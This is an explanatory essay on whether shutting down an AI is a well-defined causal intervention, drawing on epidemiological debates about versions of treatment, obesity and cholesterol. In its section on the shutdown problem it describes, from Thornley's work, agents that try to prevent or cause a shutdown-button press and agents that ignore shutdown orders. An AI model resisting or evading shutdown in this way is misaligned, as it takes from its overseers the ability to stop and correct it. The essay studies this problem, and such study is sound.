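# Is shutting down an AI a well-defined intervention?

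## Potential outcomes, versions of a treatment and the shutdown problem

In causal inference, an intervention is a change that someone makes, or imagines making, to one feature of the world to learn its effects. Examples include prescribing a drug, cutting class sizes and shutting down an AI system. A claim about the effect of such a change compares a history in which it happens with one in which it does not. At most one of these histories is real, so at least one exists only as a description. The intervention is well-defined when that description is specific enough to determine the outcome people care about.

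A description of shutdown can fit more than one action. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, corrupts a company's records while moving them from one database to another, and someone later says, "Had the AI been switched off, the records would have survived." An operator who killed the process at once might have left the records split between the two databases, with a few in neither. An operator who let the agent finish its current batch before stopping it would probably have lost nothing. Both would have switched the AI off, so it is not obvious that the remark describes a single alternative history.

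Epidemiologists and statisticians have argued for decades over when the description of a treatment is precise enough. Obesity is the standard example of one that may not be. AI safety researchers, working mostly separately, have tried to design agents that shut down on command, and their models often treat shutdown as a single event. The epidemiological work concerns tablets, surgeons and exercise rather than AI, so applying it to shutdown is an extension that needs its own justification.

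### Potential outcomes and consistency

Researchers usually describe such comparisons in terms of potential outcomes. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea for randomised experiments in 1923, and Donald Rubin extended it to studies without randomisation in 1974 (Wang, Richardson and Robins, *Causal Inference*, 2025). A unit is whatever receives the treatment, such as a patient, a firm or a running program. A is the treatment the unit actually receives, and a is any value the treatment could take. The potential outcome Y(a) is the outcome the unit would have if someone set the treatment to a.

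Imbens and Rubin (2015) begin with the example of a person who has a headache. The person has one potential outcome with an aspirin and another without, and the causal effect of the aspirin is the comparison of the two. Nobody can observe both, even if the person takes an aspirin today and abstains tomorrow, because the same person at another time counts as a different unit. Researchers therefore average over many units to estimate E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the difference between the mean outcome if everyone had the treatment and the mean outcome if nobody did.

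It matters whether we are asking about a future choice or a past one. In an example that Wang and colleagues borrow, someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. Before the flip, heads and tails had the same expected winnings. Given that you lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. "Had the AI been switched off" is about a past choice, while an engineer designing an off-switch is asking about future ones. Answering either question requires knowing what switching off consists of.

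Consistency is the condition that links the potential-outcomes framework to data. It holds when a unit that received treatment a shows the outcome Y(a). In symbols, Y = Y(a) whenever A = a. Consistency can fail if the label a covers more than one thing. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) splits it into two claims: that the treatment has no hidden versions, and that the outcome that arises naturally is the same as the one that arises when someone intervenes. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed the graphical approach to causation, argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) that consistency is an assumption only within the potential-outcomes framework.

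Their example uses invented data for a short golf hole, where players who use a putter for their second shot finish under par 10 per cent of the time, and players who chip with an iron 1 per cent of the time. This difference doesn't show that putting causes low scores, because golfers choose the putter when the ball is already on the green, often close to the hole. The 10 per cent figure therefore doesn't predict how often players would finish under par if they were made to putt from the rough. The same problem arises with shutdown. An agent that is off at noon because it had finished its work leaves tidy records, but that doesn't show that an agent would also leave tidy records if an operator stopped it at noon in the middle of a transfer.

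### The stable unit treatment value assumption

Rubin made consistency part of a broader condition, the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). As he worded it in 1986, quoted in NHS England's *Common Assumptions in Causal Inference Methodology*, SUTVA is the assumption that a unit's outcome under a treatment stays the same "no matter what mechanism is used to assign treatment t" and no matter what treatments the other units receive.

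One part of the assumption is that units do not interfere with each other. Vaccination is the standard counterexample, since its benefit to you depends on how many of your neighbours are vaccinated. Copies of an AI agent that draw jobs from a shared queue would also violate the assumption, because when one copy is stopped, the others take on its unfinished work.

The other part is that each treatment comes in a single version, or at least in versions whose differences do not affect the outcome. Imbens and Rubin imagine a bottle containing two aspirin tablets, one fresh and one so old that it has lost much of its strength. Both are labelled "aspirin", but a patient has three potential outcomes (no tablet, weak tablet, strong tablet) and the notation provides for only two. They suggest listing the weak and strong tablets as separate treatments, redefining the treatment as a tablet drawn at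 random from the bottle, or coarsening the outcome, for instance from a detailed measure of health to whether the patient is alive.

Hidden versions of a treatment matter for some units and not for others. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model to describe the Stable Unit Treatment Value Assumption*, imagine a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week on a local path, part of which is flat and part hilly. Some riders would lose weight on either stretch and some on neither, so for them the effect of cycling doesn't depend on the stretch. Others would lose weight only on the hills, or only on the flat, where they ride faster. For these riders, the effect of cycling is undefined until someone specifies the terrain. The trial's result therefore depends on how many rides took place on each stretch and on how many such riders it enrolled.

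Schwartz and colleagues add that every study violates this part of the assumption to some extent, and that narrowing the treatment to avoid the problem makes the findings less general. We can learn little about cycling from a finding about hilly rides on one path. Some working statisticians are even less concerned about the assumption. According to *Epidemiologist Donna Spiegelman sez* (2026), Spiegelman holds that valid causal inference mostly does not need SUTVA, although the post gives the assumption's second part as deterministic outcomes rather than the absence of hidden versions.

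### Three surgeons

VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, supply a notation for treatments that have more than one version. They write Y(a, k) for the outcome a unit would have under version k of treatment a. In their main example, the treatment is surgery and the version is the surgeon, so Y(1, 1), Y(1, 2) and Y(1, 3) are the outcomes a patient would have if operated on by surgeons 1, 2 and 3.

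The assumption of a single version can now be written as an equation, Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′) for every unit and every pair of versions k and k′. This is called version irrelevance. If it holds, one can drop k and write Y(a) again. It may hold for one outcome and fail for another. For example, the choice of surgeon might greatly affect survival but not the length of the scar. Where version irrelevance fails, consistency can still hold for each version, so that a patient operated on by surgeon 2 has the observed outcome Y(1, 2). But "the outcome under surgery" is then ambiguous unless the surgeon is specified.

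VanderWeele and Hernán recover a meaning for that phrase by asking which version each unit would have received. Let K(a) be the version a unit would get if someone assigned it treatment a. Then Y(a) can stand for Y(a, K(a)), and the overall effect of surgery compared with no surgery is

E[Y(1, K(1))] − E[Y(0, K(0))].

Each patient gets the surgeon the hospital would have provided. If the choice of surgeon is unrelated to how ill the patient is, the left-hand term is an average of the surgeons' survival rates, Σ P(K(1) = k) × E[Y(1, k)], weighted by the version mix, which is the probability of each version given that the treatment occurs.

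The result can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of patients survive the year without surgery, and that the hospital changes its referral pattern.

| | One-year survival | Share of patients, old pattern | Share of patients, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1 | 95% | 50% | 20% |
| Surgeon 2 | 85% | 30% | 30% |
| Surgeon 3 | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| All surgery | | 85% survive | 74.5% survive |

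Under the old pattern the average is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.85, and surgery saves five patients in a hundred. Under the new one, between five and six more patients in a hundred die with surgery than without it. The patients are the same and no surgeon has got worse, so the effect has changed sign only because the mix has changed.

VanderWeele and Hernán conclude that a statement such as "treatment is on average better than control" always refers to the current policies for assigning versions of the treatment. They think the average is still useful. A patient who must decide on surgery but cannot choose the surgeon needs exactly this number, as does a health service that cannot send everyone to its best surgeon. Researchers can estimate it without knowing which surgeon treated whom, but their data must cover anything that influences both whether a patient has surgery and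 which surgeon performs it. If a generous health plan makes an operation more likely and also steers its members to surgeon 1, researchers who leave the plan out of the comparison will attribute some of its effect to surgery.

The same reasoning applies if records take the place of patients and, again for illustration, survive 98 per cent of orderly stops and 60 per cent of abrupt ones. A company that has stopped its agents many times for routine maintenance, nine times in ten in an orderly way, will find that the records survive about 94 per cent of its shutdowns. In an emergency, its operators may stop them abruptly four times in five, and the figure drops to about 68 per cent. The maintenance log was accurate, but it measured the overall effect of shutdown under a mix of versions that does not carry over to emergencies, when shutdown matters most.

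In the surgery example, the hospital first decides on an operation and then chooses a surgeon. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that the order can also be reversed. If a researcher records only whether people exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, the number of minutes arguably comes first, and the treatment is a label applied afterwards to 30 minutes, 31 minutes and so on. High loneliness is a clearer case, since many different events can cause it and none of them follows from it. Shutdown seems to have both structures. An operator may order a shutdown and then choose a method, but someone may also apply the label "off" to any of several prior conditions of a machine.

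### When an intervention is well-defined

None of this provides a test for whether a given phrase is precise enough. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in an *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and others, complained that the notion of an intervention in this literature was "entirely unclear" and asked what makes one well-defined. VanderWeele answered in a letter to *Epidemiology*, *On Well-defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2018), and gave the details in its eAppendix.

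On his account, a hypothetical intervention that sets X to x is only a specification of the event or state X = x, which may be contrary to fact. The intervention is well-defined with respect to an outcome Y and a population if, for each individual, the state X = x, together with the state of the universe and the laws of nature, entails one value of Y or one probability distribution over its values. It is ambiguous if several states of the universe fit the description X = x and some of them entail different outcomes. If they all entail the same outcome, the intervention can still be well-defined. If the condition fails for even one individual, the intervention is ambiguous for the whole population.

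Whether an intervention such as shutdown is well-defined depends on the outcome being studied. In VanderWeele's blood pressure example, a treatment may be described too loosely to determine a patient's exact reading but precisely enough to determine whether it is above or below 130. Similarly, "the operator switches the agent off at noon" more or less determines whether the agent is running at 12:01, but not whether the records are intact.

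Treatments can also be more or less well defined. VanderWeele grants that most descriptions are somewhat ambiguous and that investigators tolerate different amounts of ambiguity in different settings. Imbens and Rubin agree. They consider the claim that a woman got a good job because she went to college, and ask what she would have done instead, such as join the military or an artists' colony. The alternative is unclear, but less so than for the claim that someone has long hair because she is a girl, where they can find no alternative action at all.

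The definition does not require that people be able to carry out the intervention. As Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016) write in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, "Sufficient specificity is the ideal, and not feasibility." A biologist can suppose that one genetic variant in a patient were different and everything else the same, and the supposition is clear even if no one can yet make the change. It is less clear what it means to suppose that a town were at 30 degrees rather than 40, because wind, air pressure and the weather in neighbouring towns would also have to differ, and they could differ in many ways with very different consequences. An intervention can also be feasible but imprecise. Anyone can take a pill, but if it works in the morning and not in the evening, "take the pill" is ambiguous.

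A physical button makes shutdown easy to carry out, which makes it seem like a clear intervention, but different pushes of the button may have different results, as with the pill. VanderWeele does allow that human actions tend to be less ambiguous than other changes, because it is easier to imagine one act being different while the rest of the world stays the same, and pressing a button is such an act.

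The definition may be too easy to satisfy, since someone can always add detail about "the state of the universe" until only one outcome remains. VanderWeele accepts that people repair ambiguous interventions this way, and he does not claim to have resolved the philosophical difficulties, including the status of laws of nature. In practice, the definition is most useful for working out how much more detail a description needs for the outcome being studied.

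Pearl's notation for interventions, the do-operator, does not supply that detail. His causal models are sets of equations, each of which gives one variable as a function of its direct causes. The expression do(X = x) means replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. Setting X in this way differs from observing its value. Many agents that happen to be off may be off because they crashed, so the distribution of Y given X = off carries information about crashes. The distribution of Y under do(X = off) does not, because the intervention cuts the link between X and its usual causes. VanderWeele regards his own definition as roughly equivalent to Pearl's, provided that X = x is already specific enough to entail a unique distribution of outcomes. Wang and colleagues likewise note that interventions on all the variables in such models are typically assumed to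 be well-defined. Writing do(off = 1) assumes that "off" has already been defined.

An intervention can be ambiguous for two quite different reasons, which Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, is careful to separate. He begins from the philosopher James Woodward's notion of an ideal intervention, one that takes full control of X, affects Y only by way of X and shares no common cause with Y. Real interventions often fall short. An operator who stops an agent by cutting power to a whole rack of machines may also kill the program that monitors the building's cooling, and the damage that follows does not come from the agent's being off. This is ambiguity about means: uncertainty over how a state was brought about. The effect of the state itself may be perfectly definite, and a cleaner intervention or a suitable adjustment of the data can reveal it. Ambiguity about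 realisation is uncertainty over which detailed state a coarse description refers to, and no refinement of technique removes it. If "off" covers both an agent that is paused in memory and an agent of which no copy survives, then even an ideal intervention on "off" leaves open whether the agent will act again next week. The remedy there is to change the variable. (The line is not always sharp. A half-written batch of records could count as a side effect of stopping abruptly or as part of the condition in which the agent was left.)

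### The shutdown problem

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. This formulation is from Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024), which follows earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues.

Each demand is easy to meet if one gives up the others. Thornley's example of an agent that poses no difficulty is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not represent the fact that it can be turned off. An agent that does understand this, and has goals, will usually achieve more of them by staying on. Thornley proves three theorems that make this worry more precise. Roughly, agents that have a preference about whether the button is pressed will try to cause or prevent its pressing accordingly; agents discriminating enough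 to be useful will often have such a preference; and the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

His formal setting gives the agent three actions: leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. These lead, with different probabilities, to one of two states. In one, the button remains unpressed and the agent keeps running. In the other, somebody has pressed the button and the agent shuts down immediately. This simplification is sensible for theorems about what an agent will do to a button, but it combines three things in one state that need to be considered separately when asking whether shutdown is a well-defined intervention.

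The press is the act or signal that orders a shutdown, whether or not a physical button exists. Compliance is what the system does on receiving the order, which may be to stop at once, finish a batch, or carry on. The off-state is the condition the system is in once a shutdown is complete. Thornley demands that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, which concerns the link from press to compliance. He also demands that it leave the button alone, which concerns the causes of the press. None of his three demands specifies the off-state.

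Medical statisticians often deal with chains of this kind. In *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, Goetghebeur, le Cessie and colleagues (2020) identify four candidate treatments in a programme to encourage breastfeeding: the hospital offers the programme, the mother takes it up, she starts breastfeeding, and she continues for three months. A health authority controls only the offer, and the mother controls the rest. The candidates also differ in how many different cases they group together, since "did not continue for three months" covers everyone from mothers who never began to mothers who stopped a day short.

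An operator is in the same position as the health authority. Pressing the button, do(press = 1), and forcing the agent off, do(off = 1), are different interventions, and their effects differ whenever compliance is imperfect. In clinical trials, the effect of assigning a drug differs from the effect of taking it for the same reason. Suppose that an agent running out of control has a 40 per cent chance of doing serious damage, that the risk falls to 1 per cent once it is off, and that agents obey nine orders in ten. Forcing the agent off leaves a risk of 1 per cent, while pressing the button leaves 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 40, or 4.9 per cent. The second figure is correct only if disobedience is unrelated to dangerousness. If the agents that ignore the order are also the ones most likely to do damage, which is the case the shutdown problem is about, the risk is higher.

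## Does obesity shorten life? The dispute over well-defined interventions

Being off is a condition that many different acts, such as pressing a button, can produce. Epidemiologists disagree about whether a condition can have a well-defined effect, as an act can, and their most debated example is obesity.

### Hernán and Taubman's argument

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and the traditional threshold for obesity is 30. A typical study records people's BMI, follows them for some years and compares the death rates of heavier and lighter participants. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman published "Does obesity shorten life?" in the *International Journal of Obesity*. They argued that such studies cannot answer the question because it does not yet have a definite meaning.

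Their argument depends on consistency, which is almost trivial in a randomised trial. The investigators assign each person to a treatment described in the protocol, so the outcome they observe is the outcome under that assignment. In an observational study, someone might have a BMI of 20 at the start and be alive ten years later. Whether the same person would have been alive if an investigator had brought them to a BMI of 20 some time earlier depends on how the investigator did it. The study does not record how its participants came to have their BMI, and different ways of reaching 20 can lead to different mortality, even in one person. So Y(20), the person's outcome at a BMI of 20, has no single value, and neither does any comparison that uses it, such as the difference between Y(30) and Y(20).

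In the textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) imagine a man, Zeus, who gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40 in two universes. In one, investigators cause the gain by cutting his daily exercise, and he dies of a heart attack at 49. In the other, they raise his calorie intake instead, and he has no fatal heart attack before 50. "Gain 20 kilograms" describes both cases, so it is too vague to determine his outcome. They argue that nobody can change a person's weight except by doing something else, such as altering diet or exercise, which may affect the heart in ways unrelated to weight. A weight-loss pill does not raise this problem, because taking the pill is itself the intervention.

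An investigator could make the question well defined by stating when the weight change starts and ends and what procedure brings it about. Hernán and Robins accept that the investigator would then be describing the effect of the procedure rather than of obesity. Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) reject the argument in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* and illustrate its consequences with an example. Instead of attributing 100,000 deaths a year to obesity, one would have to say that exercise could prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, the two together 120,000 and liposuction none. On his web page, Hernán gives the effect of obesity on mortality as an example of a question that people often take for granted but that is not a good scientific question.

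The objection does not apply to every effect of obesity. Suppose the outcome is whether an employer who has seen a job applicant's photograph offers them an interview. The employer responds to how the applicant looks, so Hernán and Robins allow that how the applicant became obese may not matter.

### When to stop specifying

If "gain 20 kilograms" is too vague, how much detail would be enough? Hernán took up this question in his 2016 article "Does water kill?", using the London cholera epidemic of 1854 as his example. The physician John Snow deduced that the water was killing people, but "water kills" is hardly precise. Lundberg's *Versions of Treatment* (2019), a set of slides for a sociology reading group, lays out Hernán's successive attempts to make the claim more precise.

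The water has to be fresh, since seawater is dangerous in any year. The amount has to be something like a swig, since enough clean water can also kill. The swig has to be taken from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September. People who drink nothing die too, so Hernán compares the swig with drinking all one's water from other pumps. Cholera kills by dehydration, so the question also has to specify that nobody starts a rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins.

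Hernán's rule is to keep adding detail in this way "until no meaningful vagueness remains". The word "meaningful" is needed because one could add detail for ever. The question still doesn't specify which hand held the cup, for example, and no one objects to that. Similarly, Hernán and Robins point out that a study of exercise need not record whether people run round the park clockwise or anticlockwise, because scientists agree that the direction makes no difference.

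Hernán and Robins concede that no one knows whether the remaining vagueness is harmless. Experts agree that a treatment is specific enough based on what they know at the time, and they can be wrong. For example, someone may discover that leaning to the right while running is harmful but leaning to the left is not, in which case the direction people run round the park will have mattered all along. This weakens the position somewhat, because people following Hernán's rule must remove the vagueness that affects the outcome, and they need to know a good deal about causes and effects to tell which vagueness that is.

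### Pearl's reply

Judea Pearl answered Hernán and Taubman in 2018 with an article that added "Or is it the Soda?" to their title, *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* The background was a public argument about weight. In September 2012 New York City had banned restaurants from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces, and a week later Reuters reported a projection that rising obesity would add $66 billion a year to American medical costs. Pearl observed that if Hernán and Taubman were right, the notion of obesity-related costs was undefined.

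Pearl thought his opponents had misread the notation. In their view, the probability of death given do(obesity = x) has no single value, because it depends on whether people reach x through diet or exercise. Pearl replies that the expression refers to a hypothetical minimal intervention, not to diet or exercise. This intervention sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. No doctor can do this, but Pearl imagines "Lady Nature" doing it, for example by raising the fat content of a certain muscle by 1 per cent without changing any of the things that people have to change to gain or lose weight.

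Suppose everyone has a baseline risk of 5 per cent of dying within ten years, and obesity adds 3 percentage points, a sedentary life adds 2 and smoking adds 8. An obese, sedentary non-smoker could reach a normal weight in several ways.

| | Obese | Sedentary | Smokes | Ten-year risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At present | Yes | Yes | No | 10% |
| Loses weight by exercising | No | No | No | 5% |
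| Loses weight by taking up smoking | No | Yes | Yes | 15% |
| Lady Nature removes the fat | No | Yes | No | 7% |

Hernán and Taubman would ask whether this person's risk at a normal weight is 5 or 15. Pearl would say it is 7, and that the 5 and the 15 are correct answers to different questions, about exercise and about smoking.

The example also shows why careless studies of obesity go wrong. If half the slim people in a study exercise and the other half smoke, while the obese people do neither, the slim and the obese both have a death rate of 10 per cent and obesity appears harmless. This is ordinary confounding, and the remedy is to compare people who are alike in exercise and smoking. As long as each such group contains both obese and slim people, the 3-point difference reappears. Lundberg, who takes neither side, suggests that in Hernán's own example, where people's weight depends on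 smoking or moderate exercise, one could likewise simply label these as confounding variables.

Pearl's second argument is that nothing can violate consistency, although Hernán and Taubman say that studies of obesity do. In a structural model, do(X = x) replaces only the equation for X, so if X was already equal to x, nothing changes and the solution is the outcome that occurred. Consistency is therefore a theorem. The philosopher David Lewis's account, in which a counterfactual describes the possible world closest to the actual one where its "if" clause is true, also makes it a theorem. This is because, if the clause is already true, the closest such world is the actual world.

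Pearl thinks Rubin treated consistency as an assumption because Rubin's framework has no way to distinguish the event X = x from the instrument used to bring it about. Real instruments have side effects, and without an assumption to exclude them, Rubin would have had to count those side effects as effects of X. Pearl attributes them to the instrument instead. In a 2015 blog version of *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* he compares denying that obesity has effects of its own to "saying that stars do not move because telescopes have imperfections".

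He supports this with two examples. Governments cannot stop people from smoking, but they can restrict cigarette advertising, so researchers may run experiments that vary the advertising. They still want to learn the effect of smoking on cancer, because that is a stable biological fact that holds in other countries too, whereas people's susceptibility to advertising varies from place to place. The second example is tyre pressure. By the gas law PV = nRT, one can change the pressure P only by changing the volume V, the amount of gas n or the temperature T, each of which has its own side effects. Drivers still talk sensibly about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy the road feels, without having to mention the temperature of the air.

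Pearl accepts questions about means as legitimate. One can write do(diet = z) or do(exercise = w), or define a new operator labelled with the means, but he objects to putting these quantities in place of the effect of obesity. He also accepts that some instructions have no single effect. "Paint the wall red or blue" is a disjunctive action, meaning one that a person can carry out in several ways, and so is "exercise at least half an hour each day". The counterfactual for such an action, Y(A or B), generally has a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. In the table, "reach a normal weight by exercising or by smoking" gives a risk between 5 and 15 per cent. If one also knows how likely the person is to choose each method, one can reduce the range to a single average, as VanderWeele and Hernán do using the version mix.

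In the comments on the blog version, Pearl argues that it is useful to estimate the effect of an operation that only Lady Nature can perform. If one unit of obesity by itself shortened life by 20 years, it would be worth searching hard for a way to reduce it, even one with side effects. If it shortened life by a tenth of a year, the search would waste money. This is persuasive as advice on where to look for treatments, but it can mislead about any particular treatment. Pearl also says that if smoking had no effect on cancer, raising cigarette taxes could not reduce cancer rates. That follows only if taxes affect cancer solely through smoking. In the table, an exercise programme would save lives even if obesity were harmless, because a sedentary life carries a risk of its own.

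### How far the reply succeeds

Hernán and Taubman's argument combines two complaints, and Pearl's reply meets one of them. The complaint it meets is that diet, exercise and smoking each do something to the body besides changing its weight. This is ambiguity about means, and it does not make the effect of the weight itself indefinite. It makes that effect harder to estimate, which is a different problem. (Zeus's two universes are no proof to the contrary, since he exercised more in one of them and exercise affects the heart.)

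The other complaint is that people with the same BMI may differ physically. A muscular person and a flabby one of equal height and weight have the same BMI, but there is little reason to expect them to have the same mortality. Pearl accepts that BMI is "merely a coarse proxy of obesity" and says that obesity should ideally be described by a vector of many factors, some hard to measure. He then defends the effect of that vector. His do(obesity = x) has a definite effect because x now fully describes the relevant facts about the body.

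This is a large concession, because the studies that Hernán and Taubman criticised used BMI. If a BMI of 25 covers many bodily conditions with different prospects, then by Pearl's own account do(BMI = 25) is a disjunctive action and yields a range. The theorem about consistency doesn't help, because it applies to a model in which the outcome is a function of X and the other variables, and if X is BMI there may be no such function. Lundberg states the position that a follower of Pearl has to take, which is that an effect is vague only if the causal graph is not precise enough, and that such a graph is wrong. Hernán and his opponents could both accept this, but they would still have to find out whether a given graph is precise enough, which requires the same expert judgement as deciding when to stop adding detail about the pump.

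The tyre example works because pressure is very nearly what the ride depends on. A tyre at a given pressure gives much the same ride whether the driver added air or the sun warmed it. BMI is weight divided by height squared, and no organ responds to that ratio. Blood pressure, another of Pearl's examples, is more like tyre pressure. He remarks that by Hernán and Taubman's criterion it would have no well-defined effect on anything, yet doctors measure it constantly. Vandenbroucke and colleagues supply some evidence that doctors are right to do so. High blood pressure can arise in the kidneys, the heart or the blood vessels, and several kinds of drug lower it by different mechanisms, but patients generally benefit whatever the cause or the drug. Whether a single number describes a condition well enough is an empirical question, and blood pressure may pass that test even if BMI does not.

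### The pluralists and their critics

The clinical epidemiologist Vandenbroucke, the philosopher Broadbent and the epidemiologist Pearce worry about what Hernán's advice would do to epidemiology, and are less interested than Pearl in what the notation means. They fear that if everyone followed the advice, researchers would study only interventions. Researchers could no longer treat conditions such as obesity, high blood pressure or high cholesterol as causes of disease, although they have done so for decades with great success.

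Their best historical example is smoking. In the 1950s, it was still plausible that some people inherit both a tendency to smoke and a tendency to develop lung cancer, which the statistician R. A. Fisher called the "constitutional hypothesis". The trend over time counted heavily against it, because lung cancer had become much more common within a few decades and the genes of a population do not change that fast. Time trends are normally very weak evidence of causation, and these did not resemble a trial of any specified intervention, but they mattered because they ruled out the main rival explanation.

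The example is a good one, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the pluralists draw. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt defend the formal methods in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*. They distinguish the claim that an exposure causes a disease from the claim that it raises the risk by 20 per cent. The time trends supported the first kind of claim, that smoking causes cancer. To interpret a figure like 20 per cent, a reader also has to know which levels of exposure the researchers compared. Similarly, one can be confident that obesity kills people without knowing what comparison an estimate of 100,000 deaths is based on.

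Daniel and colleagues argue that an intervention must be specific but need not be feasible. They cite a study of intensive care units (ICUs) that estimated how many patients would have died if none had acquired an infection in hospital. No known measure could prevent every such infection. The ICU researchers interpreted their estimate as the net effect of infection, and acknowledged that a real preventive measure would probably do more than prevent infection. This is close to Pearl's distinction between a state and the instrument that produces it, although it comes from the school he was attacking.

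James Robins and Michael Weissman gave the pluralists a more general answer, arguing that the theory exposes vagueness already present in causal questions. That seems right. The obese person in the table has a different risk after exercising than after taking up smoking, whatever notation a researcher uses and even if the researcher doesn't say which change is meant. But a vague question may still be worth asking, and the pluralists have a stronger argument on this point.

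Hernán and Taubman offer an hour of strenuous exercise a day as a well-specified intervention. Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that this example fails Hernán and Taubman's own standard, because an hour of running, cycling, rugby or boxing may have very different effects on a person's chances of survival. Even if the intervention is specified as running, someone can ask whether sprinting and middle-distance running have the same effect, and then whether sprinting 100 metres has the same effect as sprinting 200. Taken strictly, the rule would require researchers to answer an infinite series of causal questions before they could ask any. In their later reply, Broadbent and colleagues add that an intervention on exercise is only a surgical adjustment of one variable. They therefore see no reason not to adjust obesity directly, though neither adjustment guarantees a uniform outcome.

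Broadbent develops this into a charge that the demand fails its own test of meaningfulness. Suppose a causal claim is meaningless unless it refers to a well-defined intervention. If "well-defined" requires a full account of everything relevant to the outcome, no investigator has ever specified such an intervention, and all causal claims are meaningless, including those from trials. If investigators may fill the gaps with background knowledge and educated guesses, they are reasoning as traditional epidemiologists do about the effect of obesity, and interventions lose their privileged status. Broadbent compares the demand to logical positivism, the view that a statement is meaningless unless one can say which observations would verify it. He argues that people can talk about a thing before they can define it, just as they can report a dog bite without a zoologist's definition of a dog.

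The charge succeeds against anyone who says that "obesity shortens life" is meaningless, and some of Hernán and Taubman's wording invites that reading. It is much weaker against the view in Hernán and Robins's textbook, where vagueness is a matter of degree, some always remains, and experts decide how much to tolerate. On that view, the useful comparison is between amounts of vagueness, such as how widely mortality varies among the ways of exercising for an hour a day and among the ways of having a BMI of 25. Broadbent and colleagues suspect that it varies at least as much for exercise, and perhaps more. They may be right, but only data could settle it, and the answer could differ for outcomes other than mortality.

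By the end of the exchange, Broadbent and colleagues thought that VanderWeele and colleagues now accepted that obesity may be a cause and were only concentrating on causes that are easier to handle. They called this close to their own position, which is that conditions like obesity are causes but need other methods besides the formal ones. Eisenberg-Guyot, Kezios and colleagues (2025) continue the discussion in *Inconsistent consistency*, which examines the assumption of well-defined interventions as it appears in applied research.

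### Two readings of "the AI is off"

None of these writers was thinking about switching off a computer program, so applying their arguments to shutdown extends them. Pressing the button resembles the weight-loss pill in Hernán and Robins's examples, and being off resembles the weight. One can study the effects of pressing the button directly, but a claim about the effects of being off can mean two things.

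The effect of shutting down an AI can mean the effect of its being off. Following Pearl, we suppose that the agent is not running from noon onwards and that everything else works as it did before, including whatever responds to the agent's absence. If a database automatically undoes a half-finished change when the program making it disconnects, that reversal is part of the effect of being off.

It can also mean the effect of a particular way of reaching the state. Cutting power to the whole rack may also stop the database, and then nothing undoes the change until someone restarts the machine. There is nothing to undo if the agent finishes its batch first.

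Daniel and colleagues describe a property that helps separate the readings. They call a hypothetical intervention non-invasive if applying it to everyone would change nothing for those who already have the value it is meant to produce. Exercise is an invasive way to produce a normal weight, because it also benefits sedentary people who are already slim. Cutting the power to the rack is an invasive way to turn an agent off, because it would take down the database even if the agent were already off.

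Which reading someone needs depends on their purpose. An operator choosing between a power switch and an orderly stop needs the effects of each method, and an average over methods could mislead. An investigator who wants to know whether the agent's continued running caused some damage needs the effect of the agent being off, as does an engineer wondering whether a faster switch is worth building. If the agent had already sent the harmful messages by noon, being off afterwards would not have recalled them, and a better way of turning it off at noon would not have helped.

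Pearl's defence lets us talk about the effect of a state only if we describe the state in enough detail for the outcome we are studying. "Off" doesn't specify whether the agent is paused or deleted, or whether its credentials still work. For questions about what happens next week, "off" may therefore be more like BMI than tyre pressure.

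## Total cholesterol: when one value stands for several states

Total cholesterol is a simpler test case than BMI because it is a sum of known components, whereas nobody has a full list of the bodily conditions that share a BMI of 25. One component, low-density lipoprotein (LDL), promotes heart disease, and another, high-density lipoprotein (HDL), protects against it. Researchers once thought heart disease depended on the total, and they assigned patients to diets that raised or lowered it. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein et al., 2017) recounts that some of these experiments found that higher total cholesterol reduced heart disease, while others found the opposite. The results could conflict because a diet can raise the total by raising either LDL or HDL.

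### Two mixtures with the same total

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) built a small model of this history with invented probabilities. Each component is either low or high, and the total is medium when exactly one is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
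| High | High | High | 30% |

A hypothetical patient with low HDL and low LDL has a risk of 40 per cent. A drug that raises only HDL would bring total cholesterol to medium and lower the risk to 10 per cent. A drug that raises only LDL would also bring the total to medium, but raise the risk to 80 per cent. Raising the total to medium is therefore ambiguous even if neither drug has side effects, because different levels of HDL and LDL can add up to the same total.

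Perfect randomisation doesn't help. If investigators randomly assign such patients to the HDL drug or a placebo, they will find that a medium total cuts the risk by three quarters. A second team using the LDL drug will find that a medium total doubles it. Both trials are free of confounding, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that nothing in either one would reveal that its result depended on how the investigators changed the total. They think an analyst could reasonably report the range from 10 to 80 per cent, put probabilities on the mixtures, or answer "can't tell". Reporting a single figure, like the one from either trial, is misleading unless the report makes clear that other figures were possible.

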